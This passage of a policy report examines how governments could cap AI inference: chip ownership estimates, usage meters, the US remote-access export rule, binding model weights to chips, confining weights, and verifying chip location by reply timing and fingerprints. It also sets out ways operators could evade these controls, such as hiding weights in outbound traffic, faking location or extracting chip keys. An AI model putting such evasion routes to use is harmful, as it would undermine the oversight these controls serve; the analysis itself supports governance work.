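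Large clouds also sell *reserved throughput*, in which the customer pays by the hour for a guaranteed number of tokens per minute, whether or not it uses them. The reservation doesn't cover particular chips, so the provider can still move the customer's requests between replicas or replace the hardware. A customer that wants particular chips has to rent whole servers and run the model itself, which requires having the weights.

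So a government that only wants its own agencies' inference to stay in the country can already buy that, if it is willing to trust the provider.

### Whose chips they are

The company that developed a model often doesn't own the chips that run it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures this in *H100-equivalents*, which compare a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an Nvidia H100. OpenAI was using 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs just under a million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

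According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI rents chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Epoch AI thinks Amazon's Trainium2 chips may have made up over half of Anthropic's fleet, measured by power. It estimates that one campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of them, with the computing power of 470,000 H100s.

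Cloud companies also sell access to these models under their own names, through their own gateways. Epoch AI estimates that running Claude for customers of other companies' services used about 10 per cent of Anthropic's total computing power in 2025. The chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models may add up to 25 per cent to the fleet that OpenAI controls, and Epoch AI's figure of 1.74 million probably excludes them. If an authority asked OpenAI to report every chip running its models, OpenAI might therefore answer honestly and still leave out many of them.

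A cap on inference would also need a rule for chips that aren't running a finished model. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, after giving a larger share to research the year before. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. If OpenAI still had an even split at the end of the year, about 870,000 H100-equivalents were serving users. The company could have roughly doubled its inference by pausing research, without acquiring more chips, to the extent that its research chips were suitable for inference. A cap based only on the chips assigned to inference would not count this reserve.

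### What the meters count

Companies measure inference in several ways, for billing, planning or compliance. None of the usual meters counts instances.

| Meter | What it records | Who normally reads it | Why it doesn't give the number of instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text read and written | The model provider, and the customer on its bill | The same total can come from a few fast instances or many slow ones |
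| Requests | Separate calls to the model | Whoever runs the gateway | One agent may make hundreds of calls, and a call may last a second or an hour |
| Chip-hours | Time for which a customer rents chips | The cloud company and its tenant | An idle hour counts the same as a busy one |
| Reserved throughput | Tokens per minute that a provider guarantees | The provider and the customer | The customer decides how to divide them |
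| Power | Electricity that a site draws or can draw | The site's operator and its electricity supplier | Training uses power too, and newer chips do more with each watt |
| TPP | Rated speed of the installed chips | Chip sellers and export officials | It leaves out memory and doesn't depend on use |

The scheduler on each replica has to track how many instances are in its batch to form it. Some gateways limit how many requests a customer can have open at once, which comes close to capping that customer's instances. But this information stays in the operator's logs, and when several gateways serve the same model, counting all its instances would require combining the logs of competing companies.

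An outsider can still estimate the average number of instances running at once from two of the other measurements. DeepSeek generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, or about 1.94 million per second. Analytics Vidhya gives an average output speed of 20 to 22 tokens per second, so an average of between 88,000 and 97,000 instances were writing replies at once. With about 1,800 chips in use, that is roughly 50 instances per chip. The estimate leaves out paused agents and stored conversations, and it is possible only because DeepSeek chose to publish both numbers.

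Outsiders can learn a company's power capacity and spending more easily, but estimating its computing capacity from them takes more assumptions. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, but didn't make clear whether this covered only the computers or whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch AI judged it much more likely that the figure covered only the computers, and worked out which Nvidia chips would draw that much power. It checked the result against a separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services and typical rental prices. The two methods gave 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, but 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024. Outside estimates can therefore be off by a third even for a company that publishes its power capacity, and they don't show how the chips were used.

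### The American rule on remote access

The United States now uses one of these meters, TPP, to set a legal limit. The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence when a supplier knows that a foreign data centre gives restricted companies more than 12 million TPP. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba among these countries.

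The rule depends on paperwork rather than measurements from the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a chip seller must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. "Knowledge" of a violation includes awareness that one is highly probable. If a data centre won't supply the information, the law presumes the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

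According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centres count as linked if their networks let them share resources and balance work as one system. Going through an intermediary may not avoid the threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS interprets the requirement to cover a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for, or provides them to, a Chinese company.

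The main exception is for *commercial recommender systems*, which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and posts. The data centre must provide the computing only for that purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a system that generates new content doesn't qualify, which excludes chatbots. The rule makes no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. Under National Law Review's interpretation, a Chinese company can rent computing from a site in Virginia without triggering the new control.

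Officials will review licence applications case by case, so the requirement isn't a ban. Data centres that were already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). One question the rule leaves open, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), is what happens to an operator that applies but gets no licence within the 90 days.

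Lawyers also doubt whether the bureau has the authority for all of this. Export law covers goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out a chip in Malaysia ships none of these to its customer in China. The bureau took this view in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to amend the law to cover remote access (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale reports that the bureau had campaigned for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power.

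When a data centre abroad starts to serve a restricted customer above the threshold, the bureau treats the hardware's change of use as a "transfer" of the chips within that country. Existing law already regulates such transfers. This argument is strongest for new shipments, which are exports in the ordinary sense. It is weaker for chips that have been in the same building for two years, and WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

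The bureau has also reinterpreted a 2023 control, and now maintains that the control already required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than 50 per cent of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments "contestable". If the courts reject the bureau's view of remote access, the rule could lose much of its force over data centres that already have their chips, though Congress could restore that force by passing the bill.

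### The threshold in racks and instances

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can provide up to 757 of them without crossing the threshold of 12 million. A GB200 rack does 720,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2.88 million, or 40,000 per chip. National Law Review uses 36,000 per chip, its rating for the related B200. With either figure, a data centre can provide at most four racks without crossing the threshold.

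At 11,400 instances per rack, four racks could run about 46,000 instances of Kimi K2.6 at chatbot speed with 8,000-token contexts. They could run about 14,000 with 25,000-token contexts and about 1,200 with 128,000-token contexts. The 46,000 instances would generate about 138 billion tokens a day, not far below the 168 billion that DeepSeek's whole service generated in a day in early 2025.

This is a small amount of hardware for large developers. OpenAI was using about 2,300 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier US regulation that never took effect in practice, would have allowed a customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The site would also be hard to spot from its electricity use. Based on Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, 757 H100s and their servers draw about one megawatt, and four GB200 racks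 draw about half that. In guidance from 2025, the US government told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use. The import figures would be more useful here.

The number of agents below the threshold also depends on the type of chip. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so an operator could provide 757 of them. At 1.4 agents per chip, the figure in the coding-agent benchmark NVIDIA reported, they would support about 1,060 agents. National Law Review rates a B300 at 54,000 TPP, so an operator could provide 222 of those. If each supported 57.5 agents, as the GB300 did in the same benchmark, they would support about 12,800, or twelve times as many.

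Pooling also makes the threshold harder to apply. The calculation is simple when a Chinese company rents 500 H100s outright, but less so when it buys tokens from a pool of 10,000 H100s and accounts for 5 per cent of the pool's work. The company has access to 7.9 million TPP if only its share of the work counts, in which case the data centre needs no licence, but to 158 million if every chip that might handle its requests counts. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. This would remove the ambiguity, but the operator would lose some of the savings from pooling.

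The threshold caps how much hardware a customer can use, but not how long they can use it. Below the threshold, a restricted company can choose the model, the number of instances and the total output. The rule also removes the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, so it does nothing to keep a model on the chips that officials are counting.

The line probably hinders training more than inference. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, which implies tens of thousands of chips for each. A company with 757 H100s would need far longer to finish one, and training works best on chips with fast links between them. Inference replicas don't need to communicate with one another, so a Chinese company could rent four racks in each of ten unconnected data centres, provided it used less than half of each site, and run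 about 450,000 instances in total. To stop this, officials would have to show that the ten sites were working as one, and the only thing connecting them might be the customer's own gateway.

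## Making a model run only on particular chips

A fixed number of chips limits a model's use only if the model can't run on other hardware. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed several ways to bind a model to particular chips, some much harder to undo than others.

### Computation that dies with its hardware

The strongest binding would be a model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are useless on any other device. Geoffrey Hinton called this *mortal computation* in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), because the computation "dies with the hardware". Chip makers normally try to make every chip of a given type behave identically. Hinton imagined hardware whose connections and electrical responses vary from one device to the next in ways that nobody has measured. A network trained on such a device would learn to use that device's quirks, so its weights would work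 only there.

Ordinary software is *immortal* in this sense because the same program or weights can run on another copy of the hardware. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) formalizes the distinction for an argument about consciousness. It starts from the fact that every processor has an instruction set, a list of basic operations that programs can rely on. Let C be the class of all computations. A computation c is immortal if there is a class of reference computations, c_ref ⊂ C, such that c consists of members of c_ref carried out in some order, with the results of some feeding into others. Otherwise, c is mortal.

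Kimi K2.6 is immortal by this definition, because running it means doing a long series of multiplications, additions and other standard operations. Kleiner counts all current AI as immortal.

Kleiner also points out that Hinton's idea has two readings. A mortal computation might be an ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows, or it might use properties of the hardware that no ordinary program can capture. On the first reading, someone who measured the device precisely enough could simulate it on another machine, so how securely the model is tied to its chip would depend on how hard the device is to measure.

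Ororbia and Friston (2023) argue in *Mortal Computation* that mortality would save the operator energy and make hardware cheaper to build. In a conventional computer, moving data between the processor and a separate memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic on that data. A mortal device could avoid this movement by doing the arithmetic inside the memory.

The drawback is that nobody could copy or move the model. A company can now start fifty replicas from one file, but it would have to train fifty mortal devices separately. The devices also couldn't share what they learned in the usual way. When developers train a model on thousands of chips, groups of chips hold the same weights, process different examples, and then average their weight updates. Averaging works because a given weight has the same function in every group. That wouldn't be true of mortal devices, so each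 would have to learn from the others' outputs, as in distillation, which is much slower.

Anyone who could put enough questions to a mortal device could also get around the binding by distillation, which means training an ordinary model to imitate the device's answers. The imitation might be worse, but it could be copied and run on other hardware.

### A model wired into a chip

The Canadian company Taalas has built something that looks similar. In February 2026 it announced the HC1, a chip with the language model Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by the company's co-founder Bajic, gives the chip's speed as 17,000 tokens per second for each user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 in its own trial of the company's chatbot, compared with about 230 on an Nvidia H200, according to Nvidia.

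The HC1 is fast because its weights are part of the circuits that do the arithmetic, so it never has to fetch them from memory. This takes a lot of silicon. The chip has about 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres and holds eight billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips at the same density.

The operator can still change the context length and fine-tune the model with *low-rank adapters*, small sets of extra weights that modify what the built-in ones compute. According to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, memory on the chip holds these extra weights along with the KV cache. But the chip can't run any other model. It also stores its weights in only 3 or 6 bits each, and Taalas acknowledges that this makes the answers somewhat worse than a GPU's.

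Bajic says Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, the developer Willison (2026) guessed that the lead time was long, since Llama 3.1 was already a year and a half old. At the launch, Taalas planned to follow the HC1 with a mid-sized reasoning model and then, by winter, a frontier model on a denser second generation of chips.

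AMD, a much larger chip company, has bought Taalas. It announced the deal on 6 August and said it planned to combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2026). The purchase closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of which depends on certain conditions, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026).

A regulator could more easily estimate the maximum number of model instances from a count of chips like the HC1 than from a count of GPUs. If 17,000 tokens per second is the chip's total output, one chip can run about 490 instances at 35 tokens per second, provided their KV caches fit. A thousand chips can then run at most about 490,000. Distilling a smaller model with the same skills wouldn't raise this limit, because these chips couldn't run the smaller model. The owner also couldn't use them to train a new model.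 Fine-tuning would complicate inspection, because an inspector who had approved the built-in model wouldn't know how it behaved with an adapter added.

The HC1 is tied to Llama 3.1 8B, but the model can still run on other hardware because anyone can download it. According to heise online, a compressed version runs, very slowly, even on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. Fewer people would have copies of a secret model, but its developer would probably keep the file to work on the next version, and whoever designed the chip would need the weights to lay out the circuits. The model would be bound to the chips only if all of these people deleted their copies, and an outsider would have trouble confirming that.

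*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) ranks wired-in weights as the most physical of three ways to protect a model, above device fingerprints and encryption. The paper considers companies that want to stop others from copying their product. Wiring in the weights may help these companies because they never have to hand over a file. Encryption does more for someone who wants to limit the number of instances everywhere, because it acts on the file itself.

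### Weights that only approved chips can decrypt

Encrypting a model's weights makes copies of them useless without the key. But chips have to decrypt the weights before they can calculate with them at a practical speed, and an administrator of the server could then read the decrypted weights from memory. *Confidential computing* protects against this in hardware by keeping data and code hidden from the machine's operator while they are in use. Nvidia has offered it on its data-centre GPUs since the H100.

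Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how it works on a server with Intel processors and eight B200s. With a key server added to control who can decrypt the weights, the process goes like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip. The chip can use it to sign messages, and anyone can check from the manufacturer's published certificates that a signature came from a genuine chip.
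2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer within the computer. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the server's own operating system never has. As the software loads, the processor also calculates a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the software.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hash, and the GPU signs a report about itself. This is *attestation*.
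4. The virtual machine sends both reports to the key server, which holds the key to the weights. The key server checks the signatures, compares the hash with that of the approved software and looks up the chips on a list. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can read.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

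If the chatbot company did this, technicians at its Malaysian site could restart or unplug the servers but couldn't read the weights. None of the five steps depends on where the chips are.

Attestation shows only that a chip is genuine and running approved software, which could be true of any B200. The list in the fourth step binds the model to particular chips, so the strength of the binding depends on who controls the list. If the company runs the key server, it is protected against thieves and dishonest hosts, but it can add as many chips to the list as it likes. To limit the company, a government would have to control the key server, or at least share control of it.

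The government would also have to make sure the company had kept no unencrypted copy from training. One solution is to train the model in protected memory from the start, so that nobody ever holds unencrypted weights. Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight B200s was 10 to 13 per cent slower in confidential mode, which a developer might tolerate. But they tested only one server, and developers train leading models on thousands of chips in many servers.

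Scher and Thiergart doubt that decryption restricted to certain chips would withstand physical attempts to extract a chip's private key unless manufacturers harden the chips substantially.

### What confidential inference costs

Two sets of measurements from 2026 show how much performance recent chips lose when they run confidential inference. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, produced one. Yin and Wang (2026), who work for Phala, tested a server with eight B300s and reported the results in *The Serialized Bridge*. Both companies have an interest in good results, but each study compared the same hardware with the protection on and off, and both report large performance losses with ordinary software.

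The arithmetic hardly slows down. In Yin and Wang's test, a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. They explain that the GPU blocks outside access to its memory rather than encrypting every byte, so it can process data already there at nearly full speed. The delays come from traffic between the CPU and the GPU, which has to pass through an encrypted channel.

Asad and Grunseid traced one delay to the encryption, which adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work. In a test with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the processor did this about 185 times per decode step. The step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, and output fell by a third. The remedy is to record the whole series of instructions once and let the GPU replay it as a single unit. In a simplified test program, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

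Yin and Wang found a different problem in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. By default, vLLM copies the results of one step out of the GPU while it prepares the next. In confidential mode these transfers have to run one at a time, so trying to overlap them wastes time. Turning this overlapping off recovered 57 per cent of the loss.

| Test | Chips | Ordinary output (tokens/s) | Confidential output (tokens/s) | Loss |
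|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, default software, 64 requests at once | One B200 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 39% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, default software, 128 requests at once | One B300 | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21% |
| The same, with overlapping turned off in confidential mode | One B300 | 4,522 | 4,104 | 9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software, 128 requests at once | Eight B200s | 6,042 | 5,717 | 5% |

Losses were smallest with adapted software and fairly long replies. Under those conditions, MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, lost about 3 per cent of its speed on eight B200s and 1.5 per cent on four. The loss rose to 14 per cent when replies were only 256 tokens long, because encrypted traffic between the GPUs during prefill made up more of the work. If the rack that runs 11,400 instances of Kimi K2.6 lost 3 per cent, it would run about 340 fewer. Operators who configure their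 software well therefore have little reason to reject confidential computing as too slow.

Sharing chips between models is harder because it involves moving a lot of data in and out of the GPU. With its default loader, vLLM took 287 seconds to load gpt-oss-120B onto a confidential B300, which is too slow for most operators to switch models for a brief rise in demand. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that prepared several encrypted channels in advance and used them in parallel. Restoring stored KV caches was also slower. In one test, the time to the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds, but changing the scheduling setting brought it back to 413.

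Large models need confidential computing to work across several chips. On H100s, an operator had to give one customer a whole group of linked GPUs. A B300 server can be divided into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang ran two separate groups of two GPUs at the same time, and each group could see only its own chips. Within a group, data moved between GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second without passing through the server's main memory. They didn't manage to run work on all eight GPUs together, but Asad and Grunseid did on B200s. Eight B200s have more than 1,400 gigabytes of usable memory, enough to hold Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights and many conversations.

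The customer can check the processor and the GPUs, but not the software that links the GPUs, which the host still controls. Neither team tested a model spread over several servers, which Asad and Grunseid consider a harder case. It matters for services like DeepSeek's, which move each conversation from a prefill server to a decode server. Asad and Grunseid also assumed the system was secure and measured only its overhead.

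### Networks that need a hardware key

Confidential computing hides a model's correct weights. Researchers have also developed ways to share the weights openly, by changing them so that the network gives bad answers unless the hardware supplies a secret.

*LLA* (2025) applies this to generative models. In each layer of a language model, one set of weights produces a long list of intermediate numbers and another set combines them. The method uses a secret key to shuffle the list between these two steps, and rearranges the model's weights to match. If the key puts four numbers in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the second set of weights is arranged in that order too. A wrong key pairs numbers with the wrong weights, and the errors carry through to the output. The accelerator holds the key in small circuits placed just after its multiplication circuits, with negligible effect on speed, power use and chip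 area.

*Authority Backdoor* (2025) instead trains an image classifier to depend on the device. Some training images have a particular signal added and correct labels, while others have no signal and random labels, so the network learns to be accurate only when the signal is present. An authorized device derives the signal from its own hardware and adds it to each image. A thief who runs the network on another machine gets useless answers.

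A third approach uses part of the model as the key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) selects some of the weights that affect the output most and keeps only those in protected memory, while the rest can be stored in an ordinary file. This needs less protected memory than sealing the whole model. The owner can update the model by changing only the protected weights, so the old lock still works.

Device fingerprints could make the secret harder to copy. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between any two chips, and a circuit called a *physical unclonable function* turns them into a number unique to each chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes combining such circuits with memory that does its own arithmetic, so that the model computes correctly only on the matching chip. This comes close to Hinton's mortal hardware, except that the developer still has a normal copy of the model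 and can prepare versions for other chips.

All of these methods are meant to protect a model's owner from thieves. The *LLA* method locks a model after training, so the owner starts with an unlocked version and can make locked versions for any number of devices. If the owner might want to evade the limit, these methods have the same weakness as a key server run by the company. An encrypted file is useless without its key, but a thief with a locked network has most of a trained model and could try to repair it with further training. How much that would cost for a leading model is an open question.

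### Guarding the weights instead

Scher and Thiergart discuss two further options that put less trust in the chips. The simpler one is to keep the weights inside the data centre that trained the model, or a small number of others, and watch those sites closely. If the weights never leave, inspectors know where all the model's inference happens. Scher and Thiergart consider this the most promising way to monitor every copy of a model and estimate that it would take one to five years to develop.

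The security would have to be much better than usual and work even against the people in charge of the building, because a government that operates a data centre could order its staff to make a copy. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that countries might have to collaborate on security at these sites, with continuous monitoring.

Confinement would also disrupt how companies now sell inference through competing clouds. A developer that confined its weights to two or three guarded sites would have to give up many of these arrangements or bring all the hardware to those sites.

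One safeguard would be to limit how much data can leave the site. Scher and Thiergart mention a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt that relies on a model being much larger than its answers. A rack that produces 400,000 tokens per second sends out about 1.6 megabytes of text per second, at four bytes per token. If the site's connection allowed no more than that, a thief who took over the whole connection would need three and a half days to send out Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes, and every user would notice that the service had stopped. Hiding the weights in 1 per cent of the traffic would take about a year.

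But a site with 100 such racks needs a connection 100 times as fast, and 1 per cent of its traffic could carry the weights out in less than four days. Upload limits therefore protect small sites better than large ones, unless the operator divides a large site into separately limited parts or inspectors look for weights hidden in the replies. Upload limits also don't stop an employee from taking the weights out on a portable drive.

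The other option is to split the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest, more speculatively, that a monitored data centre could perform a small but essential part of the computation, such as one of the model's layers, while chips elsewhere did the rest. For each token, those chips would send their intermediate results to the data centre, wait for it to apply its layer, and continue with the result. Inspectors would need to watch only the data centre, even if some of the other chips were in secret locations, because none of them could generate a token without it. The data centre could also count tokens and stop processing them after an agreed number, which none of the other bindings allows so directly.

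Distance would slow this down. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre from Malaysia to Toronto and back. If every token required a round trip, an instance in Malaysia could produce fewer than seven tokens per second, compared with the 35 that users expect. Speculative decoding would help, because the central site could check several guessed tokens in one round trip. The data would also be much bulkier than text. If the model passes on 7,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, a rack producing 400,000 tokens per second would send 5.6 gigabytes per second to the central site and receive as much back.

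Scher and Thiergart name several other difficulties. The central site must keep its layer secret even from the country that hosts it. The layer must be necessary for the model to work, and very hard to work out from its behaviour. This is difficult to achieve because the outside chips see all of the layer's inputs and outputs. One rack would collect about 35 billion input-output pairs in a day, and its operator could use them to train a replacement. Inspectors at the central site would also struggle to tell what the model was doing, since they would see lists of numbers rather than questions and answers. Scher and Thiergart propose that the outside sites send the text as well, and that the central site re-run a small share of it on the full model to check that it matches.

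### One unprotected copy

All of these bindings, except truly mortal hardware, fail once somebody has a complete, working copy of the weights outside the protected system. That person can copy the weights again, and nobody can recall the copies. The approved chips would still check signatures and block unauthorized software while the same model ran on other hardware.

An unprotected copy of a model could come from many places. Developers save versions throughout training, compress the model for different chips, give it to researchers for experiments and send it to cloud partners. Encrypting the version that serves customers doesn't protect these other copies. Binding can't work for an open-weight model, because its weights are already public.

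Defenders of binding can reply that strong security would make leaks rare, and that a rare leak is better than a file that anyone with access can copy. This is reasonable as far as theft is concerned. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* cites a 2024 plan from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with 167 measures for protecting weights, many of which don't depend on new chips. A thief would also need a group of expensive chips to run a model as large as Kimi K2.6, so a leak to someone without them does less damage.

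Small risks add up when many sites hold the weights. Suppose each site has a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak over three years is about 11 per cent with two sites and 45 per cent with ten. These percentages are only illustrative, but because each added site raises the risk, a developer that wants to rely on binding should keep the weights in few places, even if every chip there is well protected.

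Protecting the weights from thieves doesn't stop the owner from breaking the limit. A company or government that trains a model in the ordinary way has the weights before anyone seals them, so it can keep a copy without breaking any encryption. To avoid relying on the owner's word that no other copy exists, a treaty partner would have to be involved before training began, with some control over the keys and the building.

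## Proving where a chip is

A model bound to certain chips can still move if somebody moves the chips. If a government lets the chatbot company put chips in Malaysia but not in China, it will want better evidence than the company's word that the chips are still in Malaysia. The argument for a hardware limit depends on outsiders being able to get such evidence. The method that has attracted the most interest is timing how long a chip takes to answer a message.

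### What a reply time can prove

Suppose that a *landmark server*, a trusted server at a known place, sends a random number to a chip. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and sends it back, and the server measures the total time, t. In that time the message travelled to the chip, the chip produced a signature, and the reply travelled back. If the chip is at distance d and signals travel at speed v, each of the two journeys took at least d/v. So t is at least 2d/v, which means that

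d ≤ v × t / 2.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip. The number that the server sends the chip to sign must be random, so that the operator can't collect signed answers in advance and leave an ordinary computer near the server to send them.

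For example, a chip's owner might say it is in Johor, Malaysia, just across the strait from Singapore, while officials suspect it is in Shenzhen. A landmark server in Singapore could test the claim by timing the chip's reply. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server and can't be in Shenzhen. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres, an area that includes Shenzhen, Johor, Jakarta and Manila. To rule out Hainan, a Chinese island about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, the server would need a reply in under 20 milliseconds.

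The owner can easily delay a reply, but this only increases t and widens the possible area, which still includes the chip's true position. Delay can therefore hide that a chip is in Shenzhen, but it can't produce the 4-millisecond reply that would place the chip near Singapore. So officials would have to treat a slow reply as a failure to prove the location, and investigate, even though the cause might only be a bad connection.

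Real replies are slower than the minimum because internet traffic takes indirect routes. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2024, illustrates this with measured times between Asian cities. A one-way message from a data centre in Tokyo to Osaka took 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the sender within 933 kilometres and rules out China. A message from Shanghai to Osaka took 24.24 milliseconds, which only puts the sender within 4,848 kilometres, although Shanghai is about 1,400 kilometres away. The two cities are easy to tell apart, but mainly because the ordinary route from Shanghai is so slow.

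### A network of landmark servers

The design IAPS proposed needs software on each chip to respond to messages from servers. Nvidia and AMD could probably add this software to their existing AI chips with a firmware update. The rest of the system is a network of perhaps several dozen ordinary servers in data centres. A few would be enough for all of South America or Africa, which are far from China and Russia, while parts of East Asia would need one for each large city.

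Brass and Aarne estimated that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They priced each server at roughly $1,500 to $3,000 initially, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year, so 40 servers would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite the 2024 report as their source but give a much higher figure of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, plus up to $1 million for the firmware. Even the higher figure is small for this industry. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia’s Blowout Q2*.

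Satellite positioning would be more precise than timing, but GPS signals are weak inside data centres and easy to fake. IAPS cites a demonstration of such faking with equipment that cost about $200. Timing is harder to fake, though an operator could try in several ways.

One way to make a chip look closer than it is is to lease *dark fibre*, a private optical line that avoids the detours and queues of the public internet. This works against systems that estimate distance from typical message delays, but not against the strict limit of 100 kilometres per millisecond. Even on a perfectly straight fibre, a message from Shanghai would need about 7 milliseconds to reach Osaka, so a cutoff of 6 would still exclude it. But the cutoff has to be that tight, and some honest owners' chips would respond too slowly to meet it.

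Radio and laser links can carry signals faster than fibre. To account for them, the distance calculation would have to use the speed of light in a vacuum, which allows 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time. A reply to the Singapore server would then rule out Shenzhen only if it arrived within about 17 milliseconds. Brass and Aarne applied the vacuum speed to real reply times and thought that chips in their declared locations might fail the test in more than half of cases.

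An attacker can also target the servers. Some systems estimate a position by combining the times from many servers, called landmarks, and IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could move the estimate by about 700 kilometres. Servers inside China would locate chips near its borders most precisely, but they would also be the easiest for Chinese security services to access.

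### Making sure the right chip replies

A signed reply shows where the key is. If a smuggler could copy the key out of a chip, he could leave the key on a cheap computer in Johor and run the chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia didn't design its confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that laboratories have tools, such as focused ion beams, that might extract a key. They propose identifying the chip by its physical quirks instead of by a key that could be stolen.

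The method makes many of the GPU's processors race to add one to the same counter, and each records the value it finds there. The order in which they reach the counter depends partly on tiny differences from manufacturing, so the list of values works as a fingerprint. A number called a seed changes which threads take part and how long each waits. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it, and the landmark server would later send one of those seeds and compare the chip's answer with the recorded fingerprint. The server would use each seed only once, because an operator could store an old answer and send it again.

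Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s, running each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. With a single run, they identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. With the better match of two runs, they were right every time, and the lower bound of the confidence interval was 98.5 per cent.

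This is a good result for telling apart chips of the same model, but it is difficult to combine with timing. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and the round trip from Singapore to Shenzhen adds at least 26 milliseconds, which is less than 1 per cent of the run time. An operator who finished the run 1 per cent sooner, for instance by slightly overclocking the chip, could hide the whole distance. Tee and Happel recognise this problem in general terms and say that the method needs repeated testing by people trying to break it. They also haven't shown that fingerprints stay the same after a chip has travelled, aged or run at a different temperature.

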